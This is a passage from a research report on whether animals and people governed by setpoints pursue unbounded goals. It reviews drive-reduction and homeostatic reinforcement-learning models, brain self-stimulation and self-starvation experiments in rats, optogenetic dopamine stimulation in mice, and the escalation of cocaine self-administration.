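# Do homeostatic organisms pursue unbounded goals? The evidence from animals and people

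## Setpoints, drives and four meanings of "unbounded"

Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps an internal quantity, such as blood sugar or temperature, near a target level called the setpoint. When the quantity drifts from its setpoint, the gap produces a drive, a motivation such as hunger or thirst, and the animal looks for food or water. As the gap closes, the drive should fade and the animal should turn to something else.

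Much behaviour does not fit this pattern. Laboratory rats press levers to send electrical pulses into their own brains. People take drugs to the point of ruin or eat much more than their bodies use. Some rodents and birds hoard food, and people who already have a great deal of money, status or power often seek more. These cases raise the question of whether satiable drives reliably prevent runaway pursuit, or whether learning and culture let organisms escape their setpoints. The answer depends partly on experiments and partly on the meaning of "without limit", which can refer to several different things.

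### Thirst as an example

In thirst, the regulated quantity is the concentration of dissolved particles in the body's fluids. Its normal range is 280 to 295 milliosmoles per kilogram, according to *How to Limit Interdialytic Weight Gain in Patients on Maintenance Hemodialysis*, so the setpoint is a narrow band. *Oral Cooling and Carbonation Increase the Perception of Drinking and Thirst Quenching* notes that a rise of only 1–2% in plasma concentration can bring on thirst. Thirst is the drive, and drinking is the behaviour that reduces it.

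Satiation means that an animal pursues something less as it gets more of it. People who drink after severe dehydration report that the first water is very pleasant, that the pleasure shrinks as they go on, and that drinking to excess becomes unpleasant. *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation* describes these reports and adds that thirst goes away tens of minutes before the water reaches the circulation. A thirsty animal therefore stops drinking while its blood is still too concentrated. To stop it then, the brain must predict, partly from sensations in the mouth, what the water will do once the body absorbs it.

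Animals can also drink before they need water. Mice drink more shortly before they sleep, despite having no physiological deficit, and *Clock-driven vasopressin neurotransmission mediates anticipatory thirst prior to sleep* (2016) traces the increase to the brain's daily clock. Mice denied this extra water were significantly dehydrated near the end of the sleep period. Allostasis is regulation that anticipates needs, in which the setpoint itself moves with experience or expected demands. *Allostasis* (2012) calls the premise of homeostasis flawed, arguing that correcting errors after they occur is inefficient and that a well-built body prepares for needs before they arise. The mouse results fit that account, but they also fit a simpler one in which the setpoint stays fixed and the animal acts on an expected shortage.

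### Hull's theory and its modern form

In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* (1949), the psychologist Clark L. Hull tried to turn the idea of drives into an exact science, with eighteen numbered postulates and equations for most of them. His drive-reduction theory holds that an animal is rewarded by a drop in the nerve signals that a need produces. A response grows stronger when it occurs close in time to such a drop, so a rat that presses a bar, gets food and becomes less hungry will be more likely to press it again.

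Hull also gave a formula for the strength of a learned response at a given moment:

strength = drive × intensity of the signal × incentive × delay factor × habit

The incentive term grows with the weight of the food on offer, and the delay factor shrinks as the wait gets longer. Because the terms multiply, a drive of zero makes the product zero, however strong the habit and however large the meal. Hull estimated that the hunger drive rises in a roughly straight line for the first three hours without food, levels off, rises again to a maximum at about 59 hours, and then falls as starvation weakens the animal, until at around 100 hours it is barely enough to produce a response. But Hull allowed that some drives partly activate habits learned under a different drive, so a well-fed but thirsty rat might still work a little for food.

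Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, rebuilt the theory with the mathematics of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves open what the reward is, and the person who builds the model simply chooses it. Keramati and Gutkin derive it from the body. They treat the internal state as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated quantity, and define drive as the distance D between that point and the setpoint. Reward is the fall in drive:

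r = β(D before − D after)

The constant β only converts units of drive into units of reward, and Keramati and Gutkin's own formula amounts to setting it at 1.

Suppose a creature regulates a single quantity h, with a setpoint of 10, a drive of D = |10 − h| and β = 1. A meal that moves h from 4 to 8 cuts the drive from 6 to 2 and earns a reward of 4. A meal of the same size that moves h from 8 to 12 earns 0, because the creature ends as far above the setpoint as it began below it. If h is already 10, the same meal raises it to 14 and earns −4, a punishment. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) restates the theory and keeps the feature that eating at or beyond the optimum raises the drive and so carries a negative reward.

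The creature gains nothing by leaving the setpoint on purpose for the pleasure of coming back. Going from 10 to 14 gives a reward of −4 and returning gives +4, so the total is zero. If the creature also discounts the future, so that a reward one step later counts for only 0.9 of its value, the return is worth 3.6 and the trip loses 0.4. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, for any agent that discounts, the plan that collects the most reward also keeps the discounted sum of deviations smallest. Their algebra also implies a cap, since total discounted reward equals the starting drive minus an amount for every later deviation. A creature that starts at 4, which is 6 away from the setpoint, can never collect more than 6 in total. Under these assumptions, the argument for expecting a homeostatic creature to stop is sound.

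The guarantee depends on the shape of the drive. Keramati and Gutkin prefer a drive that grows faster than the distance from the setpoint, which makes food more rewarding to a hungrier animal. If drive is the square of the distance, moving from 4 to 5 gives a reward of 11, moving from 9 to 10 gives a reward of 1, and each unit past 10 brings a larger penalty than the one before. Now suppose a food is so tasty that every bite adds a bonus of 4 to its effect on drive. The creature eats past 10 but stops at 12, because the next bite would bring a penalty of 5, which is more than the bonus. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations of such food, the internal state likewise settled above the setpoint. With the plain distance |10 − h|, however, every bite past the setpoint brings a penalty of only 1, so the creature never stops eating. Whether a constant extra reward produces an overshoot or a runaway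 therefore depends on how steeply the penalty rises.

Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents without any such bonus, starting them 30 units from the setpoint with no knowledge of which actions were good or bad for them. On average the agents converged on the setpoint, and none strayed more than 61 units from it in 1,500 steps.

The model also accounts for anticipation. Keramati and Gutkin simulate an older experiment in which animals received a daily cue followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, which shows that they had learned to warm themselves in advance. An agent with a fixed setpoint learns to do the same, because a small early deviation prevents a larger one later. Behaviour that looks like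 a moving setpoint can therefore come from an agent that has a fixed setpoint and predicts disturbances well.

### Feeding the stomach and the vein

If animals are rewarded by a fall in drive, food should be just as rewarding however it enters the body. Experimenters have tested this by delivering nutrients directly into the stomach or a vein, so that the animal gets the calories without tasting them. Berridge (2018) reviews the results in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* and finds drive reduction to be a surprisingly poor reward. In some studies, rats that could press a bar to feed themselves through a stomach tube did not press at all. They learned to press when each delivery came with a taste of saccharin, though the sweet taste alone was not enough either. In studies where rats did work for stomach feeding, they earned only about 30% of their normal calories. Hungry rats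 also ran to a place where they could drink milk, but walked slowly to one where they expected it to be delivered into the stomach.

Berridge makes the same objection to treating drive reduction as a stop signal. Dogs that received a full day's calories intravenously, and could also eat freely, kept eating their usual amounts and soon became obese. On a simple reading of Hull, they should not have eaten. Berridge concludes that hunger and thirst act mainly by making food and water more attractive. This idea belongs to the theory of incentive salience. Incentive salience is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on behaviour, as distinct from the pleasure the reward gives.

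Both halves of this evidence need qualification, the stop signal more than the reward. *Intravascular Food Reward* (Oliveira-Maia, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) showed that sugar in the blood can change what a rat prefers. Each rat drank plain water on the side of a box it had initially liked less, while glucose flowed into a vein with each lick. With a 50% solution in the jugular vein, the share of drinking on that side rose from 0.13 to 0.82. A 5% solution in the same vein had no effect. The strong solution raised blood sugar to more than five times its baseline, whereas an oral dose that also changed the rats' preference raised it by about a third, so the jugular result is weak evidence about ordinary meals. But when the 5% solution went into the hepatic portal vein, which carries blood from the gut to the liver, the share rose from 0.17 to 0.69. Calories can evidently be rewarding without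 any taste if they arrive where the body normally detects them.

The review *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* offers a reason why bar-pressing is nonetheless so weak. Food in the stomach acts too slowly for an animal to link each small delivery to a particular press, and it is rewarding only in large volumes.

The gut is good at limiting how much an animal eats. *Learning of food preferences* (Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues, 2021) describes hungry rats whose food drains out of the stomach through a tube before it can reach the intestine. These rats taste and swallow normally and eat for hours without becoming full, but a small amount of food placed in the small intestine ends the meal. *Intact vagal gut‐brain signalling prevents hyperphagia and excessive weight gain* reports that a dose of fat in the stomach reduced later eating in normal rats but not in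 rats that had lost the nerve signals from gut to brain. In *Regular exercise augments gut-brain communication and visceral feedback control of appetite*, fasted mice received half a kilocalorie into the stomach. Sedentary mice then ate less by about the same amount, though the drop was not statistically significant, and mice that ran regularly cut back by more.

Given these results, the obese dogs seem less convincing as evidence that satiety is weak in general. Feeding by vein bypasses the intestine, where many of the signals that curb eating seem to start.

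A 1969 experiment by McFarland separated the two functions, showing that water delivered directly into the stomach satiated animals but did not reward them. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow one delivered water instead, into the mouth for one group and directly into the stomach for the other. The first group took up the yellow key and later slowed down as their thirst went away. The second group never took it up. Yet when McFarland varied how much of the water came by each route, the animals stopped after the same total, whatever the mixture.

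Keramati and Gutkin use this experiment to repair Hull's theory. They propose that the brain cannot wait for digestion, so it uses taste and smell to estimate how much a mouthful will reduce the drive, and computes reward from that estimate. Food that bypasses the mouth gets an estimate of zero and so gives no reward, though it still changes the internal state and eventually ends the pursuit. Saccharin gives reward without calories because its sweetness leads the brain to expect them. The proposal explains a good deal, but the portal vein result is hard to reconcile with it, since those rats tasted only water. Keramati and Gutkin also acknowledge that their proof that reward-seeking keeps the body stable holds only as long as the estimate is unbiased. If something makes the brain overestimate what a reward will do for the body, the animal can keep pursuing that reward past the setpoint.

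Some nutrients may not have a setpoint. Berthoud and colleagues report good evidence that animals actively defend their intake of salt and protein, weak evidence for carbohydrate, and little or none for fat. Low energy stores raise the intake of all three macronutrients, but the body doesn't seem to monitor dietary fat specifically.

### Four tests

In this report, a pursuit counts as unbounded if it meets at least one of four tests. People who argue about "insatiable" animals or humans often have different tests in mind.

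*No satiation* means that pursuit does not fall as the animal gets more. The rats with draining stomachs meet this test for hours at a time, because the food drains out before it reaches the intestine. A little food in the intestine stops them, so their hunger is as satiable as any other rat's. A failure to stop is therefore evidence of no satiation only if the normal stop signals were able to work.

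*Override of vital needs* means that the animal gives up food, water, sleep or safety to keep up the pursuit. Even a perfectly homeostatic animal can do this for a while. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, a large deficit in one quantity lowers the reward value of goods that serve another, and real animals behave accordingly. Hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. A desperately thirsty animal may ignore food until it has drunk. It would be hard to reconcile homeostasis with an animal that neglects a worsening need in order to pursue something its body does not lack.

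*Escalation* is a lasting rise in the amount an animal takes as its experience with the reward grows. A shift in the setpoint is enough to produce it. If the setpoint in the worked example moves from 10 to 14, a creature resting at 10 now has a drive of 4, so it eats until it reaches 14 and stops. Its intake has risen permanently, but it is still sated after every meal. Some researchers explain drug addiction by a shift of this kind. Escalation becomes a runaway only if the setpoint keeps moving, so the test is whether the rise in intake levels off.

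*No amount that counts as enough* means that one more unit is always worth having, however many someone already has. This differs from an absence of satiation, although the two are easily confused. Suppose the value of x units is the natural logarithm of x. Going from 10 units to 11 adds about 0.095, and going from 1,000 to 1,001 adds about 0.001. The value of the next unit has fallen almost a hundredfold, which is satiation, but it never reaches zero. A person with this taste would work less and less hard for more but would never turn it down if it were free. This test is the hardest to apply because no experimenter can hand out an endless supply. The evidence has to come from what people say they want, or from whether their behaviour flattens out within the measured range.

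### Bounded needs and the means to meet them

A creature can seek something for its own sake or because it helps to get something else. Food is a final need for a hungry animal, whereas money is mostly an instrumental goal. Hull's theory allows for instrumental goals, because a neutral stimulus that regularly accompanies a reinforcing state itself becomes able to reinforce behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin give money and a light that predicts food as examples. In their model, whatever reliably precedes the reduction of a drive becomes rewarding through learning.

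However, a setpoint need not limit how much an organism wants of the means to reach it. A person can have a setpoint for food in the stomach without having one for the money that buys it. Suppose the creature with a setpoint of 10 uses up one unit a day and can replace it for one coin, so that each coin, on the day it is spent, moves h from 9 to 10 and earns a reward of 1. With a discount of 0.9 per day, a coin for today is worth 1, a coin for tomorrow 0.9, a coin for the day after 0.81, and so on. Every additional coin has some value, so no number of coins is enough, even though the creature never wants h to be above 10. But the total value of infinitely many coins is only 10, and if the effort of earning each coin reduces reward by even 0.01, the creature stops at 44 coins.

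So a bounded need can support an unbounded goal, but only weakly when the future is predictable and getting more takes effort. The support is stronger if the organism cannot tell how long a famine will last, or if the same resource also provides warmth and safety. A large hoard is therefore poor evidence against satiable drives until one knows what the hoard is for. One can test this by securely meeting the underlying need and seeing whether the organism pursues the resource less. If it keeps pursuing the resource long past any possible use, then either the resource has become an end in itself or it was serving another need all along, perhaps one without a setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that have a regulatory system behind them, and they leave social rewards as an open problem.

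## Rats that stimulate their own brains

An animal self-stimulates when it works to deliver electrical or light pulses to its own brain through an implant. The pulses don't correct any deficit in the body, such as a lack of food or water. If animals were rewarded only for moving closer to a setpoint, they would have no reason to want the pulses, yet some rats press a lever thousands of times an hour to get them. The experiments support a narrower claim than the popular story that a rat with such a lever will press it until it starves. The results depend heavily on where the electrode sits and when the rat can eat.

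### The discovery

James Olds and Peter Milner found the effect by accident at the Montreal Neurological Institute and published it in 1954. Olds had trained as a psychologist and knew little about the brain. According to *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (Norgren, 2015), Milner taught Olds to implant electrodes, and the two set out to stimulate the reticular formation, a region of the midbrain.

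Olds missed the target in his first rat, and an X-ray showed that the electrode had ended up well forward of it. He put the rat on a table top and switched on the current whenever it stood in a particular corner. The rat kept going back there. When Olds began switching on the current at another spot, the rat came to prefer that spot. It died before the tests were over, and Olds and Milner could not recover its brain, so nobody knows exactly which tissue the electrode had reached. For the next tests, Milner built a Skinner box, a chamber in which an animal presses a bar for a reward.

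Other researchers had already stimulated the same areas without noticing that animals would work to receive the stimulation. In 1936 Erna and Frederic Gibbs reported that cats purred when current reached 3 of more than 400 sites in their brains, all at the back of the lateral hypothalamus. The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger, thirst and body temperature. Norgren adds that Olds later found that rats stimulated themselves fastest in the same area as those three sites.

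*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the method once it was established. Two thin silver wires, bare only at their tips, ran through a hole in the rat's skull to the chosen site. When the rat stepped on a pedal, current flowed for at most half a second, and the rat had to release the pedal and press again to get more. It received no other reward. With the current off, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal was where they stood to look out of the box, and then about five times an hour or less. When the current was on and the electrode was in a rewarding site, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. At the best sites, they learned within a minute or two and then pressed once or twice a second.

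The rate of pressing varied with the site stimulated. It reached 7,000 presses an hour in part of the midbrain and was often around 5,000 at the back of the hypothalamus. At the front of the hypothalamus it was between 400 and 1,100, and at the very front of the forebrain it was about 200. Many of the best sites lie along the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus.

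Olds thought the results directly contradicted drive-reduction theory. Hull had equated reward with a drop in the nerve signals that a need produces, but these rats worked to add nerve signals. Rewarding sites were also common. In one early survey of 76 electrodes, rats sought stimulation at 36 sites and avoided it at 11.

Olds tested whether the rats wanted the pulses or whether a small box with a pedal in it simply produced a compulsion to press. He had hungry rats run a maze, with food at the end for one group and a stimulation pedal for the other. The stimulation group's first run of the day took over 100 seconds on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. These rats had received no pulse since the day before, so they must have remembered that the end of the maze was worth reaching. In another test, a rat could take three pulses at one lever but then had to cross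 an electrified grid to get three more at another. Well-fed rats tolerated far more painful foot shocks for these pulses than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours tolerated for food.

### Twenty-six hours of pressing

To test for satiation, Olds left rats with the pedal for a day or two. One rat, with an electrode in the hypothalamus, pressed it more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, then slept, woke and resumed at the same rate. Other rats with hypothalamic electrodes also kept pressing for as long as they physically could.

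Rats with electrodes in the forebrain behaved differently. One, with its electrode in the septal area, a forebrain region well in front of the hypothalamus, pressed the pedal 1,000 times a day whether it had access for one hour or 24. Olds concluded that forebrain stimulation produces some genuine satiation and that hypothalamic stimulation does not.

The hypothalamic result is weaker evidence against homeostasis than it first appears, because a pulse, unlike a meal, changes no regulated quantity. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the rat therefore gets a bonus for every press and never incurs the penalty for overshooting. Like the rats with draining stomachs, it gets no stop signal. Both cases show that the limits on hunger and thirst depend heavily on effects inside the body that an experimenter can remove, but neither shows that those limits don't exist.

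But that explanation cannot be complete, because the septal rat slowed down even though septal pulses have no nutritional consequences either. Either something at that site reduces the value of further stimulation or the cells there become less responsive over hours of stimulation, and counts of presses cannot show which.

### Hunger and hormones

If some pulses excite the same cells as food does, a hungry rat should work harder for them. Olds tested rats hungry one day and full the next, raising the current every eight minutes. Many pressed faster when hungry, but only within a limited range of currents. At 10 microamperes, one rat averaged 200 percent more presses when hungry than when full, but it showed no difference at any other current. Olds explained the narrow range by arguing that hunger matters only when the edge of the electric field falls across hunger-sensitive cells. Within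 the hypothalamus, all the large effects of hunger came from electrodes near the back.

Sex hormones had similar effects at other sites in the brain. Olds castrated trained rats, let their hormone levels fall and then injected testosterone. One rat had its electrode in the caudate nucleus, deep in the forebrain. It responded well to a current of 15 microamperes when its testosterone was high, but did not respond even to 55 when its testosterone was low. Across 16 rats, hunger raised the response rate at the sites where testosterone lowered it, and lowered the rate where testosterone raised it. The reward system therefore seems to contain partly separate circuits for different needs.

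Later work also found that hunger affects self-stimulation. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that every rat that ate when this brain area was stimulated also self-stimulated at a high rate, and that going without food often raised the rate a great deal. In *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward* (1980), Rolls, Burton and Mora found nerve cells in monkeys that responded to food when the animal was hungry but not when it was full. Satiety also weakened self-stimulation near those cells.

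The body's needs therefore affect self-stimulation, and at some brain sites a full stomach makes the pulses less attractive. But a drive can strengthen or weaken a pursuit without being able to end it. The feeding results are also puzzling, because if hunger is an unpleasant state that animals try to reduce, a pulse that makes a rat eat should be a punishment, yet rats work hard for it. One possible explanation is that the pulses make things more wanted without making the rat feel a need, an idea associated with the theory of incentive salience.

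### Rats that starve themselves

The starvation story comes mainly from experiments published in 1965. Routtenberg and Lindy let rats press a lever for food for only one hour a day, and during that hour the rats could press another lever for brain stimulation. Some starved themselves. Spies gave hungry rats a choice between food and stimulation in a maze. Rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus kept choosing stimulation through long periods without food, while rats with electrodes elsewhere showed no such preference.

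Spies suggested that the pulses imitate the brain's signals of having eaten, so that a starving rat no longer registers its hunger. If so, the rats are not making a trade-off. Rossi and Stutz (1978) tested this in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*. They deprived 16 rats that had already learned to self-stimulate of water for 23½ hours a day. For four days, each rat then had half an hour a day with two levers, one for water and one for pulses. After two weeks of recovery, the same rats repeated the procedure with food in place of water.

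Rossi and Stutz classed a rat as a self-depriver if it pressed for water or food at less than half its earlier rate on all four days and showed no sign of recovering. The same eight of the 16 rats met this standard for water and for food, and they almost entirely neglected both. Seven had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle and one in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain rich in cells that release dopamine. None of the other eight, which kept eating and drinking, had an electrode in the bundle, though three had one close by.

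During the competition, Rossi and Stutz had recorded the timing of each rat's pulses on magnetic tape. They then switched off the stimulation lever and used the tapes to deliver the same pulses while only the water or food lever worked. If the pulses made the rats feel falsely full or unable to eat, intake should have dropped again, but it did not. The self-deprivers pressed more for food than in the preceding recovery period, though no more than before the competition began. They had neglected food because they preferred the stimulation they were earning, not because the current had abolished their hunger.

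The reason the bundle has this effect is less certain. Rossi and Stutz argue that an electrode there reaches many rewarding fibres at once. In support of this, the self-deprivers had pressed for pulses much faster than the other rats even before pressing could lose them food or water. But the strongest rewards always coincided with electrodes in the bundle, so Rossi and Stutz could not rule out that something else about the location caused the self-deprivation.

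The popular story also leaves out that none of these experiments offered food around the clock. A rat in Routtenberg and Lindy's study had one hour in which to eat, and pressing the stimulation lever during that hour left it less time for food. With food available all day, the same rat might have pressed for most of the night and still eaten enough. Routtenberg and Kuznesof reported in 1967 that rats on restricted feeding also starve themselves without brain stimulation when they live in cages with running wheels.

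Even so, a thirsty rat a few steps from a working water lever hardly touched it, day after day. Ordinary competition between needs cannot explain this, because the rat's thirst was getting worse and the pulses did nothing to relieve it.

### Stimulation that the rat does not earn

Furlanetti, Döbrössy and colleagues (2015), in *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict all this. To find out whether the medial forebrain bundle is a safe target for treating depression, they implanted electrodes on both sides of the brain in 16 rats and stimulated 12 of them continuously for three to six weeks. The rats had food and water in their cages throughout.

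The stimulated rats ate about a quarter less for up to 20 days and lost 4–6% of their weight. They regained it while the current was still on, reaching their starting weight after 16 to 25 days. They drank as much water and sugar solution as before. On the first day they moved around their cages about four times as much as usual, which may explain part of the weight loss. Furlanetti and colleagues write that these results "unambiguously refute" the idea that the reward of stimulating the bundle outweighs the need to eat.

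The results do refute a different idea, that current in the bundle is harmful in itself or destroys the appetite. The rats in this study had no lever, so they could not get more stimulation by skipping a meal. In discussing why their findings differ from the older ones, Furlanetti and colleagues note that their rats had no action to associate with the pulses and always had food. They did not check whether the rats would have worked for this stimulation. Rossi and Stutz had already found, with their tapes, that rats that starve themselves to earn pulses eat normally when the same pulses arrive unearned. The 2015 study extends that finding from half-hour sessions to several weeks.

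### Sugar against stimulation

A more serious challenge comes from an experiment in which rats did have to choose. In *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017) trained five mildly underfed rats that had electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle. On each trial, a rat pressed one lever for a half-second train of pulses or another for sugar pellets. Across sessions, the researchers varied the stimulation from barely rewarding to nearly the strongest each rat would work for, and offered either one pellet or two.

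In every condition, the rats either preferred the sugar to the stimulation or showed no clear preference. They did not fill up on sugar and then switch to the stimulation. If anything, they shifted towards sugar as a session went on.

Yet the same study also found that stimulation does not satiate rats as sugar does. McMurray and colleagues gave 13 other rats a choice between two strengths of stimulation and, in separate sessions, between two numbers of sugar pellets. The rats worked steadily for stimulation throughout the hour and consistently chose the stronger pulses. When working for sugar, they slowed down sharply and stopped favouring the larger portion. A rat can therefore prefer a sweet pellet to a reward that never loses its appeal, although the popular story treats failure to satiate and overwhelming value as the same thing.

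Rats seem to value sugar and brain stimulation on a single scale. *Reinforcement or Reward in Learning* describes experiments in which rats valued sugar solution and hypothalamic pulses together more than the sugar alone, so the stimulation offered as the alternative had to be stronger to match the combination. Stimulation is worth a finite amount of sugar to the rats.

This doesn't explain why half of Rossi and Stutz's rats ignored food altogether. The number of pulses on offer may matter most. These rats could press as fast as they liked, so they could earn many pulses in the time it takes to collect and eat a pellet. McMurray and colleagues gave one short train for each choice and then made the rat wait five seconds. Their rats also received a daily ration of ordinary food after the session, so neither option mattered much for survival. They tested only five animals, so they could easily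 have missed a modest preference for strong stimulation.

### Dopamine neurons and electric shocks

Electric current excites every kind of nerve fibre near the tip of the electrode. Since the 2000s researchers have been able to avoid this with optogenetics, a technique that uses a virus to make chosen nerve cells respond to light. Light from an optical fibre in the brain then activates only those cells.

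Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, let mice stimulate their own dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. The mice could press a lever for a series of light pulses, up to 80 times in a session. All of them learned to do so, and by late in training they were reaching the limit within an hour. The experimenters then paired every third stimulation with a half-second foot shock, set at a strength that completely stopped mice from pressing for sugar.

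The mice split into two groups. Some cut their self-stimulation by more than 80% and others by less than 20%, with only one mouse in between. The two groups had pressed equally often before the shocks began and were equally sensitive to pain in a separate test. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* reports the same division in mice that poked their noses into a hole to trigger the light.

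The share of animals that keep pressing despite shocks is now fairly well established. In *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026) gave a similar test to 124 mice, and 52 of them (42%) kept pressing. How much a mouse had pressed before the shocks did not predict whether it would continue.

The same researchers let mice choose between the light and a drop of a fatty liquid. The mice were not hungry, so the test measured which reward they preferred, not whether they would give up food they needed. When a press delivered only two short bursts of light, 27 of 68 mice preferred the fat, 28 had no preference and 13 preferred the light. When the researchers raised the reward to 30 bursts for a subset of 27 mice, 14 switched to the light, 7 had favoured it all along and 6 still chose the fat. In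 another group of 27, all of which preferred the long stimulation, 18 switched to the fat when the researchers added the risk of a shock. The other nine kept choosing the light.

Using light to stimulate dopamine neurons directly is one of the purest artificial rewards yet devised. But when the stimulation is weak, more mice prefer fat than prefer the stimulation, and when the stimulation carries the risk of a shock, most choose fat. A large minority still choose the stimulation despite that risk, even though they were treated the same way as the rest.

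### Stimulation in people

*Brain stimulation and reward* (1979), a review of the first 25 years of research, includes humans among the animals that will repeatedly stimulate their own brains, sometimes to exhaustion. The human cases come from patients who have electrodes for medical reasons, so they cannot show how common the behaviour would be among healthy people.

More recently, doctors have stimulated a branch of the human medial forebrain bundle to treat severe depression. Furlanetti and colleagues describe a small trial in which patients improved quickly and stayed better. Like the rats in the 2015 study, these patients did not have to work for each pulse, so the trial could not test whether they would have given up anything to get more.

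### Which tests self-stimulation meets

| Site | No satiation | Override of vital needs | Escalation | No amount that counts as enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medial forebrain bundle and hypothalamus | Met in sessions of up to 48 hours | Met in some rats, when they could eat or drink only briefly each day | Not met | Possibly met for the total, but not for the rate |
| Septal area and nearby forebrain | Not met in day-long sessions | Not met | Not met | No good evidence |
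| Midbrain dopamine neurons | Met within a session | Partly met: a large minority of mice accept shocks | Not met | Possibly met for the total, but not for the rate |

Perhaps the most surprising finding is that self-stimulation did not escalate. Rats in Olds's laboratory pressed at the same rate day after day for months. One rat with an electrode in the forebrain responded to each level of current in the same way every day for eight months. In the dopamine experiments, Pascoli and colleagues gave 29 mice more than 500 further trials with the weaker stimulation over a month. Their preference for it did not grow, and the mice that had started with no preference shifted slightly towards the fat. Mice do press faster during their first days of training, but so does any animal that is learning what a lever does.

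An electrode can also deliver an almost endless supply of pulses. They cost the experimenter nothing and take up no room in the stomach, so "no amount that counts as enough" is easier to test with an electrode than with food or money. Over a day or two, a rat with a hypothalamic electrode doesn't lose interest, however many pulses it has received. The rat that pressed for 26 hours stopped only because it needed sleep, and it later started pressing again.

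Mice that stimulate their own dopamine neurons seem to want a certain level of stimulation at any given moment, and to want it indefinitely. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, used light to stimulate dopamine neurons in a region next to the ventral tegmental area. Their mice did not tire of the light as they would of food. But when each stimulation required more or fewer presses, the mice changed their speed to match, as if they were holding the rate of stimulation steady. The mice in the 2015 study by Pascoli and colleagues likewise adjusted their pressing when each press produced more or fewer bursts. After an injection of cocaine, which raises dopamine by another route, they took about 30 stimulations in 45 minutes at the highest dose, compared with about 85 normally. Cocaine could have disrupted their behaviour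 in other ways, but the drop grew with the dose and faded as the drug wore off.

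## Drug intake that is regulated, escalates and often stops

Like mice that stimulate their own dopamine neurons, rats that inject themselves with cocaine seem to aim for a certain level and hold it. The rats press a lever to receive each dose through a thin tube in a vein. A rat usually takes a few doses in quick succession, then continues at very regular intervals. In a representative session reported in *The progressive ratio and fixed ratio 1 schedules of cocaine self-administration*, the rat waited an average of 71 seconds between doses of 0.3 micromoles per kilogram of body weight, and 1,113 seconds (more than 18 minutes) between doses of 12 micromoles per kilogram.

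A simple rule produces almost the same numbers. Suppose the rat presses whenever the cocaine in its body falls to 3 micromoles per kilogram, and its body removes half of the drug every eight minutes. A small dose raises the level from 3 to 3.3, and it takes 66 seconds to fall back to 3. A large dose raises it to 15, and it takes about 1,115 seconds to fall back. The rule has two adjustable numbers and only two intervals to match, so the fit is weak evidence for it, but it shows that the rat could be keeping the drug above a minimum level rather than holding the average steady. With large doses the rat took about three an hour instead of about fifty, but its hourly intake still rose from roughly 15 micromoles per kilogram to 39.

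*The ascending limb of the cocaine unit dose–response function in rats* reports that rats still waited longer between larger doses when each dose required 50 presses. They waited longer at every dose size than when fewer presses were required, and sometimes stopped pressing for the smallest doses.

### Six hours a day instead of one

Whether rats keep their cocaine intake stable depends heavily on session length. *The Science of Making Drug-Addicted Animals* (Ahmed, 2012) reviews research that began with an experiment Ahmed and the neuroscientist George Koob published in 1998. They trained rats to inject themselves with cocaine by pressing a lever and split them into two groups with similar intakes. One group had access to the lever for an hour a day and the other for six hours. The one-hour rats took about the same amount every day, and in later work intake on that schedule stayed stable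 for months. The six-hour rats took more and more, mainly by leaving less time between doses.

Ahmed estimates that about 70% of rats with long access escalate their intake, compared with about 12% of rats with short access. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let 11 rats take cocaine for six hours a day, and their average intake rose from about 7 milligrams a day to 26 in three weeks. Long access to heroin and methamphetamine has the same effect. Nicotine is the exception, probably because rats find it strongly unpleasant.

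After foot shocks, rats with one hour of access to cocaine stayed off it for at least three days, while rats with six hours went back to it sooner. In several experiments, though not all, rats with longer access would also press more times for a single dose.

Stable and escalating use are harder to separate than Ahmed and Koob's original comparison suggests. *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration* (Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37 rats from a stock bred for genetic variety were already increasing their intake from the second day of two-hour sessions. Some of that rise may have come from learning to use the lever, which was new to these rats, whereas Ahmed and Koob's rats had mastered it before the comparison began.

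### Unlimited access

The most alarming results come from rats with unlimited access to drugs. *Cocaine believed more lethal than heroin*, a 1985 NZPA-Reuter news report, describes a study at Concordia University in Montreal in which 23 rats had access to either cocaine or heroin. Within a month, 90% of the cocaine group and 36% of the heroin group had died. The cocaine rats tended to stop grooming and lost up to 47% of their body weight, while the heroin rats groomed normally, kept their weight and looked healthy.

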